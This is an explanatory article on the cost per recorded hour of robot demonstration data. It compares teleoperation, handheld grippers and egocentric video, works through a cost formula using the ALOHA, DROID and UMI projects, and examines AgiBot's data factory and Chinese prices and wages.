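# The cost per hour of collecting robot demonstration data

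## How the cost of an hour of demonstrations is calculated

Robot demonstration data are recordings of physical tasks, such as folding a towel or putting a block in a drawer, for a robot to imitate. People make most of these recordings one task at a time, often by steering a robot by remote control, so collecting them requires spending on wages and equipment that copying text from the internet does not. Published costs range from under $10 to more than $500 an hour. Much of that range comes from differences in what is counted rather than in efficiency, because some figures are for an hour of a worker's shift and others are for an hour of finished recordings, which can take several shift hours to make.

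### What a demonstration contains

A demonstration is a recording of one performance of a task. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a series of moments with an instruction in words for the whole series. Each moment holds a camera view, the state of the robot (where its joints are) and the action (where its joints should go next). In the data files for *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for robot control models, each moment consists of three colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, eight numbers for the state, eight for the action, a timestamp and a task label.

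In ALOHA, a two-armed research system, the person collecting the data moves a pair of small "leader" arms by hand, and a larger pair of "follower" arms copies them while four webcams record. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* that ALOHA stores the followers' joint positions as the state and the leaders' as the action, 50 times a second. When a follower meets resistance, it lags behind its leader, and the gap determines how hard it pushes, so recording only the follower would lose the information about force.

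The standard way to learn from such files is behavioural cloning, which Potter (2026) describes in *How to Train Your Robot*. A neural network receives the images and the state from one moment and predicts what the robot should do next. The training program compares the prediction with what the person did and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Zhao and colleagues had their network predict a sequence of upcoming actions instead of only the next one, because small errors otherwise add up until the robot reaches a position that no demonstration covered.

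Language models train in much the same way, but their examples already existed as text that people had written for their own reasons. Potter puts the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and cites an estimate of 300 trillion for all the good text available. Hardly any robot arms were folding towels, and nobody had a reason to record the joint commands of any that were. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole public supply of robot recordings at about 20,000 hours, even on a generous count.

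### Teleoperation, handheld grippers and egocentric video

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot in real time while its movements and camera images are recorded. The operator can use leader arms (as in ALOHA), virtual-reality controllers or a motion-capture suit. The data fits the robot exactly because it is recorded on that robot, but collecting it occupies the robot and at least one person the entire time.

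Collecting demonstrations with a handheld gripper doesn't require a robot. The collector does the task directly, using a copy of the robot's gripper with a camera attached, and software later converts the gripper's path into commands for a particular robot. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *SuperSuit* that the robot learns any error in this conversion as if it were correct. The device also copies one kind of gripper, so the data suit some robots better than others, as *EgoLive* (2026) points out.

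Egocentric video also removes the gripper, so a worker uses bare hands and wears a camera, usually on the head. It is the only method with a large existing stock of data. HumanNet, a collection of web video, holds a million hours of human activity, most of it egocentric. But the video doesn't record any robot actions, so software has to estimate the hand positions and translate them into robot actions.

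How well the cheaper methods can replace teleoperation depends on how much robot data is used alongside them. Ma and colleagues trained the same model on either 5,000 hours of egocentric video or 5,000 hours of robot recordings. The video version ended with 24% lower error in predicting robot actions, but both versions had also been trained on a further 1,500 robot demonstrations. Chen and colleagues tested a wearable frame whose arm joints match the robot's, which records demonstrations without the robot. Robots trained only on these recordings succeeded in 35%, 10% and 5% of trials on three tasks. Training on 100 robot-free episodes and 10 teleoperated ones raised success to 85%, 60% and 40%, about level with 110 teleoperated episodes. (An episode is one recorded attempt at a task from start to finish; some sources say "trajectory" or "clip".) A robot-free hour can therefore be nearly as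 useful as a teleoperated one, but apparently only when combined with some robot data.

### Wage, station cost, recorded hour and price

The collector's wage is the easiest number to find and the least informative. *SUN* (2026), which compares human and automated collection, prices human teleoperation at $7.25 per hour, the US federal minimum wage. It counts only the time spent actively collecting, not the pauses between attempts, and leaves out the cost of the robot and the supervisor.

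A staffed station-hour costs more because it includes pay for everyone working at the station and a share of the equipment and rent. A station is one robot with its controls, cameras and workspace.

A recorded hour means sixty minutes of accepted demonstration data, excluding resets, failed attempts and idle time. Collectors may need to work three or four hours to produce one, so anyone planning a dataset needs to budget for those working hours.

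The price a buyer pays can include the seller's profit and the cost of setting up a new task. It can be lower than the cost of production, for instance when the seller licenses the same recordings to several customers.

*PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates a labour cost of about $290 per recorded hour in North America and reports a Chinese supplier's quote of about $117 per hour. The quote is about 60% lower, but the paper warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The North American figure excludes the robot and the building, while the Chinese one is a full-service price that includes them. If both figures covered the same items, the gap would probably be wider.

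### The formula

The production cost of one recorded hour, C, is:

C = k(nw + h) + p

| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| w | full hourly cost of one collector, including payroll taxes, benefits and supervision | $25 |
| n | people per station | 1 |
| h | equipment and premises per staffed hour | $5 |
| k | staffed station-hours per recorded hour | 3 |
| p | checking, labelling and storage per recorded hour | $20 |

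The term in brackets is the cost of one staffed station-hour. The multiplier k, the inverse of the yield, is the number of staffed station-hours needed to produce one recorded hour. If k is 3, each hour at the station produces 20 minutes of accepted data.

The values in the table are illustrative, not measured. The $5 for equipment assumes a $30,000 station used for 2,000 hours a year over three years, or 6,000 hours in all. An hour of recorded demonstrations then costs 3 × ($25 + $5) + $20 = $110. That hour holds 240 episodes of 15 seconds, so each episode costs about $0.46. Labour accounts for $75 of the $110 and the station for $15, so doubling the station's price would add only $15.

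If k rises to 9 and everything else stays the same, the same hour costs $290. k can reach 9 without a major failure, for example when each 15-second attempt uses 90 seconds of station time and a third of the attempts are discarded.

Some of the example's inputs are low. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) gives $30,000 as the price of the robot used in AgiBot World, a large Chinese dataset, and this excludes rent and repairs. An ALOHA station costs under $20,000. *Why Cost Transparency Matters*, a robotics vendor's price guide, lists cameras, mounts, fixtures and a safety enclosure that add roughly $2,500 to $15,500 per station, or less than $3 an hour over 6,000 hours. The wage matters more, and $25 an hour is low for the full cost of an American collector, since the same guide puts base pay alone at $20 to $35.

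Zhang and colleagues calculated their $290 from similar parts, and its match with the k = 9 case is a coincidence. Each episode in their own collections took 36 to 65 seconds of a collector's time, including resets and pauses, and yielded 11 to 28 seconds of data. They assumed a $40 wage, a further 45% for supervision and quality review, a discard rate of one quarter, and $0.30 of processing for each episode kept. In the formula, this makes w $58 and h zero. Processing adds $39 to $98 per recorded hour, depending on episode length, which puts k between 3.2 and 4.3. The total rises to $520 under less favourable assumptions and falls to $190 under more favourable ones. They measured the timings but took the discard rate, supervision share and processing charge from one vendor's cost breakdown, and they made the estimate with the help of an AI model.

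### What moves k

Rejected recordings raise k directly. *SiMDex* (2026) kept about 12.4 hours of teleoperated data from a raw collection twice that size, which alone doubles k. The rest was rejected largely because the people recorded in the early sessions were still learning the controls.

Practice lowers the cost. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, reports that six collectors increased their output from about 180–400 successful items per working hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. The controls also affect how fast people work. Letting them move the robot's base, waist and arms at the same time, rather than one at a time, cut the median time for picking an object off the floor and placing it on a table from 35.7 to 16.7 seconds. In a simulated reaching test with a small target, an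 extra 0.2 seconds of delay increased the completion time from 13 to 26 seconds.

Studies also differ in which activities they include in the hour, so their yields are hard to compare. *EgoLoAF* (2026) includes setup, failed attempts and resets in its labour count. Chen and colleagues include failures and resets but not setup or labelling. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds of human time per teleoperated demonstration, including resets but not a 30-minute robot setup.

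The number of people is also easy to miss. Lee and colleagues used two people for teleoperation and got 14 minutes of footage per person-hour, which is 28 minutes per station-hour, or a k of about 2.1. At the example's prices, their recorded hour would cost about $138. Leaving out the second person would lower the estimate to $84.

Lower wages do not guarantee cheaper data. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared experienced and inexperienced collectors on a simulated task, fitting a square nut over a rod. When robots had 25 seconds to finish the task, those trained on the inexperienced group's data needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations to reach the same success rate, and each demonstration took 1.93 times as long to record. Inexperienced collectors therefore needed about three times the recording time, so before equipment costs, they save money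 only if their hourly pay is less than a third of the experienced group's. If a station costs $5 an hour and experienced collectors earn $25 an hour, the break-even wage falls to about $5 an hour, assuming station time grows in proportion to recording time. The difference is smaller when the robot has more time, and the study covered only one simulated task with two people in each group, so the exact fraction may not hold for other tasks or collectors.

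### Idle stations

A robot loses value as newer models come out, and rent is due on its floor space, whether or not anyone uses it. The $30,000 station loses $10,000 in value a year, and h is that sum divided by the hours people staff it each year. At 2,000 hours a year, h is $5. At 500 hours, which is plausible for a laboratory that collects data between other projects, h is $20, and the cost of a recorded hour rises from $110 to $155. A second daily shift would lower h to $2.50, but this would save only $7.50 per recorded hour, and the heavier use may wear the robot out before the three years are up.

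### Cost per episode

Many papers count episodes instead of hours, and an episode can be almost any length. The dataset in *Scalable Behavior Cloning* has 134,806 episodes in 3,553 hours, or about 95 seconds each. At $110 per recorded hour, an episode of that length costs $2.90, over six times as much as a 15-second episode at the same hourly cost. The task alone can also change the cost per episode. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a single experienced collector teleoperated 65.1 pick-and-place episodes an hour but only 13.2 crate-stacking episodes. At $25 an hour, labour costs 38 cents per pick-and-place episode and $1.89 per crate-stacking episode.

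Counting episodes instead of hours of footage also changes comparisons between methods. Lee and colleagues collected 3.2 times as much footage per person-hour with egocentric video as with teleoperation, but 5.6 times as many episodes, because people do a task faster with their own hands than through a robot. The larger ratio matters more to someone who wants a given number of completed tasks.

Cost per recorded hour does not reflect how efficiently the collector works. A collector who hesitates and takes detours completes fewer tasks in each recorded hour, yet the hour may even look cheaper because less of the shift is spent on resets. The robot also learns these inefficient movements. In the Maniformer team's tests, robots trained on demonstrations with detours reproduced about 90% of the extra distance.

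## Research collections: ALOHA, DROID and the UMI handheld gripper

ALOHA, DROID and UMI are research projects with enough published detail to fill in parts of the cost formula. Their papers report equipment and timings but not wages, so the labour costs here use an assumed wage of $25 an hour, as in the worked example.

### ALOHA

The arms account for most of the price of an ALOHA station. Zhao and colleagues used two follower arms at about $5,600 each and two leader arms at $3,300 each, for a total of $17,800. That left roughly $2,200 of their $20,000 budget for the webcams, the frame and the 3D-printed parts.

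The ALOHA researchers taught the robot six real-world tasks, such as pushing a battery into a remote control and opening a small condiment cup. One person recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, or 100 for the hardest, threading a velcro cable tie. Each demonstration lasted 8 to 14 seconds. Each task produced 10–20 minutes of data but took 30–60 minutes to record because of resets and the operator's mistakes. The yield is therefore about one third, so k in the cost formula is about 3. In *SUN*, people teleoperating in simulation produced 23.3 minutes of successful data per active hour, a similar k of 2.6.

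At $25 an hour, labour for one ALOHA task costs between $12.50 and $25. If the station lasts 6,000 hours, it adds $3.33 per staffed hour. Including labour, the station and the example's $20 for checking and storage, a recorded hour costs about $105.

The demonstrations taught the robot useful skills. It succeeded in 64% to 96% of trials on five of the tasks, but in only 20% on the cable tie task, even though that task had twice as many demonstrations. The skills were also narrow, as the objects started somewhere along a 15-centimetre line and the tests took place in the same setting as the demonstrations.

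The $105 figure also depends on using the station for plenty of other work. The six tasks together needed 350 demonstrations, or about an hour of recordings. A laboratory that bought the station only for those tasks would pay nearly $20,000 per recorded hour.

*ALOHA 2* (ALOHA 2 Team, 2024) describes a sturdier successor to ALOHA and a fleet of these robots that can collect thousands of demonstrations a day. At the original ALOHA's pace of roughly 100 demonstrations an hour, one station could collect about 800 in an eight-hour day, so three would be enough to collect more than 2,000.

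### DROID

DROID is a dataset of a one-armed robot handling everyday objects in homes, offices and laboratories. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) reports 76,000 successful episodes totalling 350 hours, which 50 collectors at 13 institutions recorded on 18 robots over 12 months.

Episodes averaged about 16.6 seconds. Each robot produced only 19 recorded hours in the year, or about 22 minutes a week. The team also released roughly 16,000 unsuccessful episodes, which it left out of the total. If these were as long as the successful ones, recording them took another 74 hours, which alone raised k by about a fifth.

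Khazatsky and colleagues give the number of collectors but not the hours they worked, so the labour cost can only be estimated as a range. If each recorded hour took 3 collector hours, as with ALOHA, the dataset took 1,050 collector hours and labour cost $75 per recorded hour. If each took 9, the dataset took 3,150 collector hours and labour cost $225 per recorded hour.

Labelling adds to this cost. Crowd workers wrote up to three instructions for each episode, and a recorded hour holds about 217 episodes, so labelling an hour could take about 650 instructions. Even at an assumed five cents each, these would cost more than $30.

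The robots are harder to price. A DROID station consists of a Franka Panda arm, a gripper, three stereo cameras, a virtual-reality headset with hand controllers, two computers and a wheeled desk. The parts list has no prices, but Zhao and colleagues describe their $20,000 budget as comparable to the cost of a single Panda arm. At $20,000 a station, which is probably low because it covers only the arm, the 18 robots cost $360,000. What that adds to a recorded hour depends almost entirely on the accounting:

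| How the robots are charged | Equipment cost per recorded hour |
|---|---|
| Whole purchase price charged to DROID | $1,029 |
| One year of a three-year life | $343 |
| Hours in use only, with k at 3 and a 6,000-hour life | $10 |
| Already owned, so no charge | $0 |

The DROID team chose the Panda partly because most of the participating institutions already had one, so its extra spending was probably near the lowest figure in the table. A new organisation copying the project would have to spend the full $360,000, but would still have 18 working robots at the end. The $343 figure seems the fairest for a project that reserves its robots for a year and uses them lightly.

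### What moving between 564 scenes bought

Setup and scene changes explain the light use, because they take up staffed time without producing any data. DROID covers 564 scenes in 52 buildings, and every session began with moving the robot somewhere new. The collector then positioned the cameras, calibrated them with a checkerboard and typed in the tasks that the place allowed. During recording, the software picked a task at random for each episode and occasionally prompted the collector to change the lighting, shift the robot or add and remove objects.

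A session typically yielded up to 100 episodes, or about 20 minutes of data. At that rate, 350 hours required about 1,050 sessions. The time spent moving and setting up is unknown, but if it took half an hour per session, it added 1.5 staffed station-hours to each recorded hour. At $30 per staffed station-hour, that adds $45 to the cost of each recorded hour.

Khazatsky and colleagues trained robots on six tasks, using 50 to 150 demonstrations of each task mixed with a larger dataset. When that dataset was DROID, the success rate was 22 percentage points higher than with the next best method in familiar conditions, and 17 points higher when testers added distracting objects or swapped the object to be handled.

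DROID also tested whether the variety of the data mattered or only the volume. One group of robots trained on 7,362 episodes from 20 scenes, and another trained on the same number drawn at random from the whole dataset. The second group did better in altered conditions. Its varied subset amounts to about 34 hours of data at the average episode length. On the three tasks in this test, robots trained on the full dataset did as well as or better than those trained on the varied subset.

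A tenth of the recording might have been nearly enough, but it would not have cut the labour by nine-tenths. Spreading 34 hours over 564 scenes leaves under four minutes of data per scene, and each scene still needs half an hour of set-up. With k otherwise at 3, the smaller dataset would take about 380 staffed hours, roughly a quarter of the 1,575 for the full one.

### UMI

Collecting demonstrations in new places is much cheaper with a handheld gripper, because nobody has to move a robot. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced UMI, a 3D-printed gripper with a trigger and a GoPro camera. The camera is its only sensor, so software has to work out the gripper's movement from the video.

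In each new place, the collector first sweeps the gripper around slowly for about a minute. The software builds a three-dimensional map from visual landmarks in this video, then matches each demonstration to the map to find the gripper's position and angle in each frame. The GoPro also stores accelerometer and gyroscope readings in the video file. These readings establish the true scale of the movement, which is ambiguous in video from a single camera, and keep the tracking going briefly when the picture blurs or shows only a bare table. Markers on the fingers show how far the gripper is open. Measured against a motion-capture system, the tracking had an average error of 6.1 millimetres in position and 3.5 degrees in angle.

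The parts for one gripper cost $73, and the camera with its accessories costs $298. A pair for two-handed tasks therefore costs $742, less than a twenty-fifth of the price of an ALOHA station. Spread over 1,000 hours of use, a single gripper costs 37 cents an hour, so nearly the whole cost of collection is labour. (The laboratory still needs a robot to run the finished skill.)

For the main test, three people recorded 1,400 demonstrations of placing an espresso cup on a saucer with its handle to the left. They worked at 30 locations, including homes, restaurants and outdoor spaces, and took 12 person-hours, or about 31 seconds of labour per demonstration. At $25 an hour, the labour cost $300 in total, or 21 cents per demonstration. The cost would be higher if the 12 hours exclude travel. The cost per recorded hour depends on how long the demonstrations lasted. If they lasted ten seconds each,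 they would fill 3.9 hours and cost $77 per recorded hour in labour.

A robot trained on this set succeeded in 43 of 60 trials in two places it had never seen, a café table and a fountain with water running over its top. Chi and colleagues also trained a robot on 305 demonstrations from a single laboratory. It succeeded in all 20 trials in the laboratory, but in the new places it failed every trial and didn't even move towards the cup. The varied set was more than four times as large, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, although DROID's equal-sized subsets also suggest that variety helps.

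UMI's laboratory tasks used 250 to 305 demonstrations each, while ALOHA's usually used 50. Even at 31 seconds each, the time for the cup task, 250 demonstrations take more than two hours, whereas an ALOHA task took an hour at most. Comparing the cost of teaching a skill therefore requires the number of demonstrations as well as the time each one takes. These figures don't show that a handheld demonstration teaches a robot less, because the tasks were different (UMI's included folding a sweater and washing a dish).

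### How much faster collection is without a robot

To compare collection speeds, Chi and colleagues had the same operator collect demonstrations for 15 minutes each with bare hands, the UMI gripper, and a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that the user pushes and twists to teleoperate the robot. The 15 minutes included resets and robot faults. On the cup task, the gripper was more than three times as fast as the SpaceMouse and 48% as fast as bare hands. On a task that involved tossing objects into bins, the gripper was 64% as fast as bare hands, and the operator completed no successful demonstrations with the SpaceMouse.

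ALOHA's leader arms would have been a stronger comparison than the SpaceMouse. Zhao and colleagues used them to juggle a ping-pong ball with a paddle, so the tosses probably failed because of the SpaceMouse rather than teleoperation in general. The cup result implies that bare hands were more than six times as fast as the SpaceMouse, a wider gap than later studies found for single robots.

Three groups made such comparisons in 2026. Lee and colleagues filmed people doing tabletop tasks with their own hands. *RoboPaint* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues) recorded people wearing gloves with built-in sensors. *DUET* (Zhao, Ge and colleagues) compared two teleoperated robots with two people doing the same joint task. The table gives the elapsed time per demonstration.

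| Study | Task | Teleoperation | Human hands | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Tabletop tasks, average | 47 s | 17 s | 2.8 |
| Fan and colleagues | Picking and placing | 54 s | 21 s | 2.6 |
| Fan and colleagues | Folding clothes | 576 s | 108 s | 5.3 |
| Zhao, Ge and colleagues | Passing a doll | 139 s | 37 s | 3.8 |
| Zhao, Ge and colleagues | Clearing rubbish from a table | 322 s | 40 s | 8.1 |

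The gap between teleoperation and gloves tends to widen as tasks get harder. Fan and colleagues collected 100 successful demonstrations of each of six tasks, and teleoperation took from 2.57 times as long as gloves for simple picking and placing to 5.33 times as long for folding clothes. At $25 an hour, one folding demonstration costs $4 in labour by teleoperation and 75 cents with gloves. The two-robot figures are less certain because they are based on ten successful demonstrations per method for each task.

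Staffing can affect labour cost as much as speed does. In Lee and colleagues' study, an episode took 2.8 times as long to collect by teleoperation as by video, and because teleoperation needed two people, it took 5.6 times as much labour. A person-hour yielded 38 episodes by teleoperation and 214 by video, so the labour cost per episode was 66 cents and 12 cents respectively. A person-hour yielded 14 recorded minutes by teleoperation and 45 by video, so the labour for a recorded hour cost about $107 and $33 respectively.

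None of these studies timed a handheld gripper, but its speed can be roughly estimated. If a gripper works at 48% to 64% of bare-hand speed, and teleoperating one robot takes 2.6 to 5.3 times as long as using bare hands, then the gripper is 1.2 to 3.4 times as fast as teleoperation. The range is loose because the tasks and controls differed between the studies. It still suggests that "over three times faster" is close to the best case, and that a gripper may save little time on simple tasks with good controls. A gripper would still save the cost of the robot and of moving it.

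### What the cheaper recordings lack

Recordings made without a robot don't show whether the robot could make the same movement. They also have to be converted into robot commands, and collection rates rarely include that cost.

UMI data needs the least conversion, because the robot carries the same fingers and camera as the handheld device. Software discards movements that the robot's arm couldn't make. The team must also measure the delays in the robot's camera and motors so the robot can act early enough to compensate. Without this correction, the success rate for tossing fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. Tracking the handheld device requires visible texture, so it can fail in a room with plain white walls.

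Gloves record finger positions and touch, but Fan and colleagues also had to build rooms with 14 cameras, scan every object in advance, translate the human hand's movements into those of a robot hand and render images of the robot doing the task. With equal numbers of demonstrations, robots trained on the converted data succeeded in 80% of trials on three tasks, compared with 100% for those trained on teleoperated data. Most of the team works at Paxini, the company that makes the robot hand in the study, so they have an interest in the method doing well.

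Ordinary video does not measure force. Lee and colleagues say their converted recordings are not yet accurate enough for jobs such as tight insertion, where ALOHA's record of how hard the robot pushes would help. Their software also needs a few hours of teleoperated video of each new type of robot before it can convert recordings for that robot.

Converting a 15-second video also takes about 695 seconds of computing on one H100, a data-centre AI chip, or 46 chip-hours per recorded hour. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this adds about $93 to the $33 of labour. The total of $126 is more than the $107 of labour for teleoperation.

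Comparing the two methods at similar success rates gives much the same answer. Lee and colleagues found that 100 converted videos per task trained a robot about as well as 50 teleoperated episodes, with success rates of 52% and 47%. Over four tasks, the videos took 1.87 person-hours to record and the teleoperated episodes took 5.26, from which they conclude that video costs about a third as much. But converting the 400 videos would take about 65 chip-hours. Including that, video costs about $177, while teleoperation costs about $145 even after adding $5 an hour for the station. Video is cheaper only if the chip rents for less than about $1.50 an hour.

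Mixing human and teleoperated demonstrations also reduces the saving. In the two-robot study, Zhao, Ge and colleagues found that human demonstrations were 5.4 times as fast to collect on average. Their best robots trained on 60 human demonstrations and 30 teleoperated ones, and outperformed robots trained on 50 teleoperated demonstrations in all four tasks. But the mixed set took only 8% to 25% less time to collect, because the 30 teleoperated demonstrations still took up most of that time.

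## Commercial data factories in China and the United States

A data factory is a site where many paid collectors work in shifts to produce robot training data, which can keep its stations busier than those in a university laboratory. The best-documented one is AgiBot's in Shanghai, which produced the AgiBot World dataset.

*AgiBot World Colosseo* (Team AgiBot-World, 2025) describes a 4,000-square-metre site that imitates homes, shops, restaurants, offices and industrial workplaces. About 100 two-armed robots recorded 1,001,552 episodes there, totalling 2,976.4 hours. Collectors steered the robots with virtual-reality controllers or motion-capture equipment. Annotators checked each episode against a standard for the task, and the team cut idle frames after noticing that a trained robot paused too long before moving.

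### How long an AgiBot episode lasts

Dividing the total hours by the number of episodes gives an average of 10.7 seconds per episode. But according to the same paper, most episodes last 30 to 60 seconds, and some last more than two minutes. A million episodes of 30 to 60 seconds would take 8,300 to 16,700 hours, roughly three to six times the stated total.

Researchers who have since used the data found far fewer episodes, and longer ones. *RoboJEPA* (2026) lists about 167,500 episodes totaling about 2,734 hours, an average of 59 seconds each. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) uses a filtered part of an earlier release, with 32,836 episodes averaging 56 seconds. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) lists 158,927 records before filtering.

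The total of about 3,000 hours therefore looks right, but the count of a million episodes is about six times too high for whole tasks. OpenDriveLab, the research group that publishes the dataset's code, gives nearly the same number, so the million isn't a misprint. It may be the number of separate steps within the tasks, which the annotators labelled one by one, though none of these sources confirms that. A whole episode probably lasts about a minute.

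### The July 2026 estimate

*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), by the newsletter Inside China's Machine, is the most detailed public attempt to calculate a Chinese factory's costs. It starts from two press reports about AgiBot's site. In one, one station in a mock drinks shop collected about 200 clips a day. In the other, the whole site had collected over a million clips in about nine months, or 3,700 a day across 100 robots. The newsletter converts both counts to hours at 10.7 seconds a clip.

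It assumes one collector per robot, a shift of 7.5 to 9.5 hours and a wage of 21 to 26 yuan an hour. The robot costs 308,100 yuan and lasts three years, which works out to 281 yuan a day.

| Per recorded hour | At the station's output | At the whole site's output |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded time per robot per day | 36 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Collector hours | 13–16 | 68–86 |
| Labour | 265–416 yuan | 1,431–2,244 yuan |
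| Robot | 473 yuan | 2,555 yuan |
| Total | 740–890 yuan | 3,990–4,800 yuan |

At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the totals are about $109–131 and $590–710. They leave out rent, labelling and quality checks. The newsletter attributes the gap between the two columns to robots sitting idle because staff are rebuilding scenes, machines have broken down, or some stations are between tasks.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful, and changing them one at a time moves the result a long way.

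| Change to the estimate | At the station's output (yuan) | At the whole site's output (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 740–890 | 3,990–4,800 |
| Robot costs 200,000 yuan | 570–720 | 3,090–3,900 |
| Robot lasts five years | 550–700 | 2,960–3,780 |
| Clips last 59 seconds | 130–160 | no change |
| Collection took six months | no change | 2,660–3,200 |
| Robots run two shifts a day | 500–650 | 5,420–7,040 |

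Clip length matters most for the single station. If its 200 clips were whole episodes of 59 seconds, they would hold 3.3 hours of data rather than 36 minutes. The longer length is also more believable. At 200 clips in a 7.5-hour shift, each clip takes 135 seconds, so the robot would be recording for 44% of the shift with 59-second clips but only 8% with 10.7-second clips. An ALOHA station records for about a third. The newsletter's shorter length has some support, because a supplier on a Jiangsu data exchange listed 25,000 clips of about ten seconds each. Still, the cost at a busy station is probably nearer 150 yuan per hour of data than 800.

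The whole-site figure is calculated from the dataset's total hours, so clip length doesn't affect it. It assumes that the public dataset contains everything the site had recorded. AgiBot trains its own models and could easily have kept some recordings private, which Inside China's Machine acknowledges would lower the cost. The figure also uses a nine-month period, from September 2024 to June 2025, but Team AgiBot-World had already described the full dataset in March, so six months would be closer.

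The robot price is the average that another manufacturer, Leju, reports for its Kuavo humanoid in a stock-exchange filing. The Pudong government's *From stage to factory floor* (2026) puts the price of leading humanoids, including AgiBot's, below 200,000 yuan. AgiBot builds its own robots, so its cost should be lower still.

Staffing has the opposite effect. Gulf Today's *China's humanoid robots aim to transform manufacturing* (2025), a Reuters story, reports 200 people operating about 100 robots, and The Japan Times adds that the site ran 17 hours a day, which suggests two shifts. If the site's total output stays as estimated, a second shift doubles the labour in each recorded hour. At the single station, a second shift would produce another 200 clips and halve the robot's share of the cost.

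### What the press visits add

*Inside China's Machine* doesn't cite the reports behind its output figures. Other visits support the station's rate but make the site's total harder to believe. *5年后,花5万就能买个人形机器人做家务?*, a Chinese financial news report by Zhongxin Jingwei, describes a February 2025 visit in which a journalist met a collector who recorded several hundred vacuuming clips a day, so 200 a day at one station is not unusual.

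The same article puts the site's output at tens of thousands of items a day, including simulated data. KrASIA's *Inside Agibot's Shanghai center, robots learn to master tasks in human-like ways* reports 30,000 to 50,000 "data points" a day from nearly 100 robots, while Inside China's Machine cites a count of just over 1,000 clips a day from another visit. A million clips would take almost three years at 1,000 a day and about a month at 30,000. These figures can't all be counts of the same thing, and the larger ones may be partly publicity.

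The whole-site cost of 3,990 to 4,800 yuan is therefore weak evidence that AgiBot loses money. The estimate is useful as a reason not to multiply one station's output on a good day by the number of robots in the building.

### Chinese prices

*具身数采隐性账本高昂* (Yu, November 2026), an article on the hidden costs of robot data, reported market quotes of 500 to 1,000 yuan ($74–147) an hour for teleoperation and 100 to 200 yuan ($15–29) for portable devices that need no robot. It put the lowest production cost of egocentric video, rather than its selling price, at 40 to 50 yuan ($6–7). The Chinese supplier's quote of about $117 in Zhang and colleagues' study falls within the teleoperation range.

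A robot and its collector cost 440 to 530 yuan a day under the newsletter's assumptions. To cover that at the quoted prices, they have to produce 26 to 63 minutes of accepted data a day. Teleoperation would be a marginal business at the original estimate of 36 minutes a day and very profitable, before overheads, at 3.3 hours. Few factories publish how much accepted data they produce per day, so outsiders can't tell which figure is typical. Yu reports that an hour of usable data costs companies 100 to 1,000 yuan.

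### The cost of processing

Sources disagree about the cost of processing the data after collection. Li Yonglu, a robotics researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said at the event Yu covered that processing costs about as much as collection. Staff have to cut long videos into separate tasks and describe each one. Processing brings the total cost of the cheapest egocentric video to 80–100 yuan an hour.

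EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed expert who told the newsletter ChinaTalk that capturing data costs about 100 yuan an hour and preparing it for robot training costs another 500 to 700. The total of 600–800 yuan is six to ten times Li's figure and would make robot-free data about as expensive as teleoperation.

Li and the expert may be describing different work. Li's example was cutting and labelling, while the expert's figure may also include converting the video into robot movements. The conversion method that Lee and colleagues tested would cost about 630 yuan per recorded hour at $2 per chip-hour, but there is no evidence that the expert had such a method in mind. Li's ratio seems reasonable for basic labelling. For video that is ready for training, the higher figure is the safer one to budget for until a supplier quotes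 a lower one.

Custom orders also cost more because the supplier may have only one customer for them. EconoTimes reports that buyers can specify the lighting, background and movements, and that exclusive rights may prevent the supplier from selling the same recordings again. An off-the-shelf dataset avoids this extra cost, but a startup executive quoted by Yu complained that cheap recordings often have poor labels and take a lot of effort to sort.

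### Chinese wages

Most reported pay for Chinese collectors is between 12 and 26 yuan an hour, or about $1.80 to $3.80. TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, a set of interviews from October 2026, is especially useful because some collectors give both their pay and their daily quota.

One collector in Shanxi earned 120 yuan for an eight-hour day shift, doing housework with a handheld gripper in each hand. The company required at least three hours of accepted recordings a day. The collector therefore earned 15 yuan per hour worked, and each accepted hour took at most 2.7 hours of work and 40 yuan in wages. A collector in Guangzhou, who wore a headset while washing dishes and moving tea sets, earned 100 yuan a day for three to four accepted hours, or 25 to 33 yuan per accepted hour.

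Collectors using head cameras lose less of their shift. One in Chongqing needed three to five hours to produce three to four accepted hours of housework video. Part-timers on similar projects earned about 20 yuan an hour. Almost everything that experienced workers recorded passed inspection, so their labour cost little more than 20 yuan per accepted hour. Only 70% to 80% of beginners' recordings passed, which raised the labour cost to 25–29 yuan. These amounts are consistent with Li's production cost of 40 to 50 yuan.

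The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* also reports pay of about 20 yuan an hour, or 200 yuan a day, for people using handheld grippers. Pay may stay low because companies often hire through outsourcing firms. The head of one data company told Yicai Global (*Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*) that the jobs would move to smaller, cheaper cities.

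Mistakes can waste a lot of this cheap labour. The manager of a Jiangsu collection team told TMTPost that one wrong setting had ruined several hundred hours of data. If the labour for each hour of data costs 40 yuan, losing 300 hours would waste 12,000 yuan, the pay for 100 day shifts at the Shanxi rate.

### Local-government money

Public funding reduces the costs that Chinese operators have to recover from customers. Shanghai provided AgiBot's premises rent-free, according to Gulf Today. In Beijing, a district supplies the building and funding for a centre with over 100 robots, while a private company supplies the equipment and staff, according to the Shijingshan District government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025).

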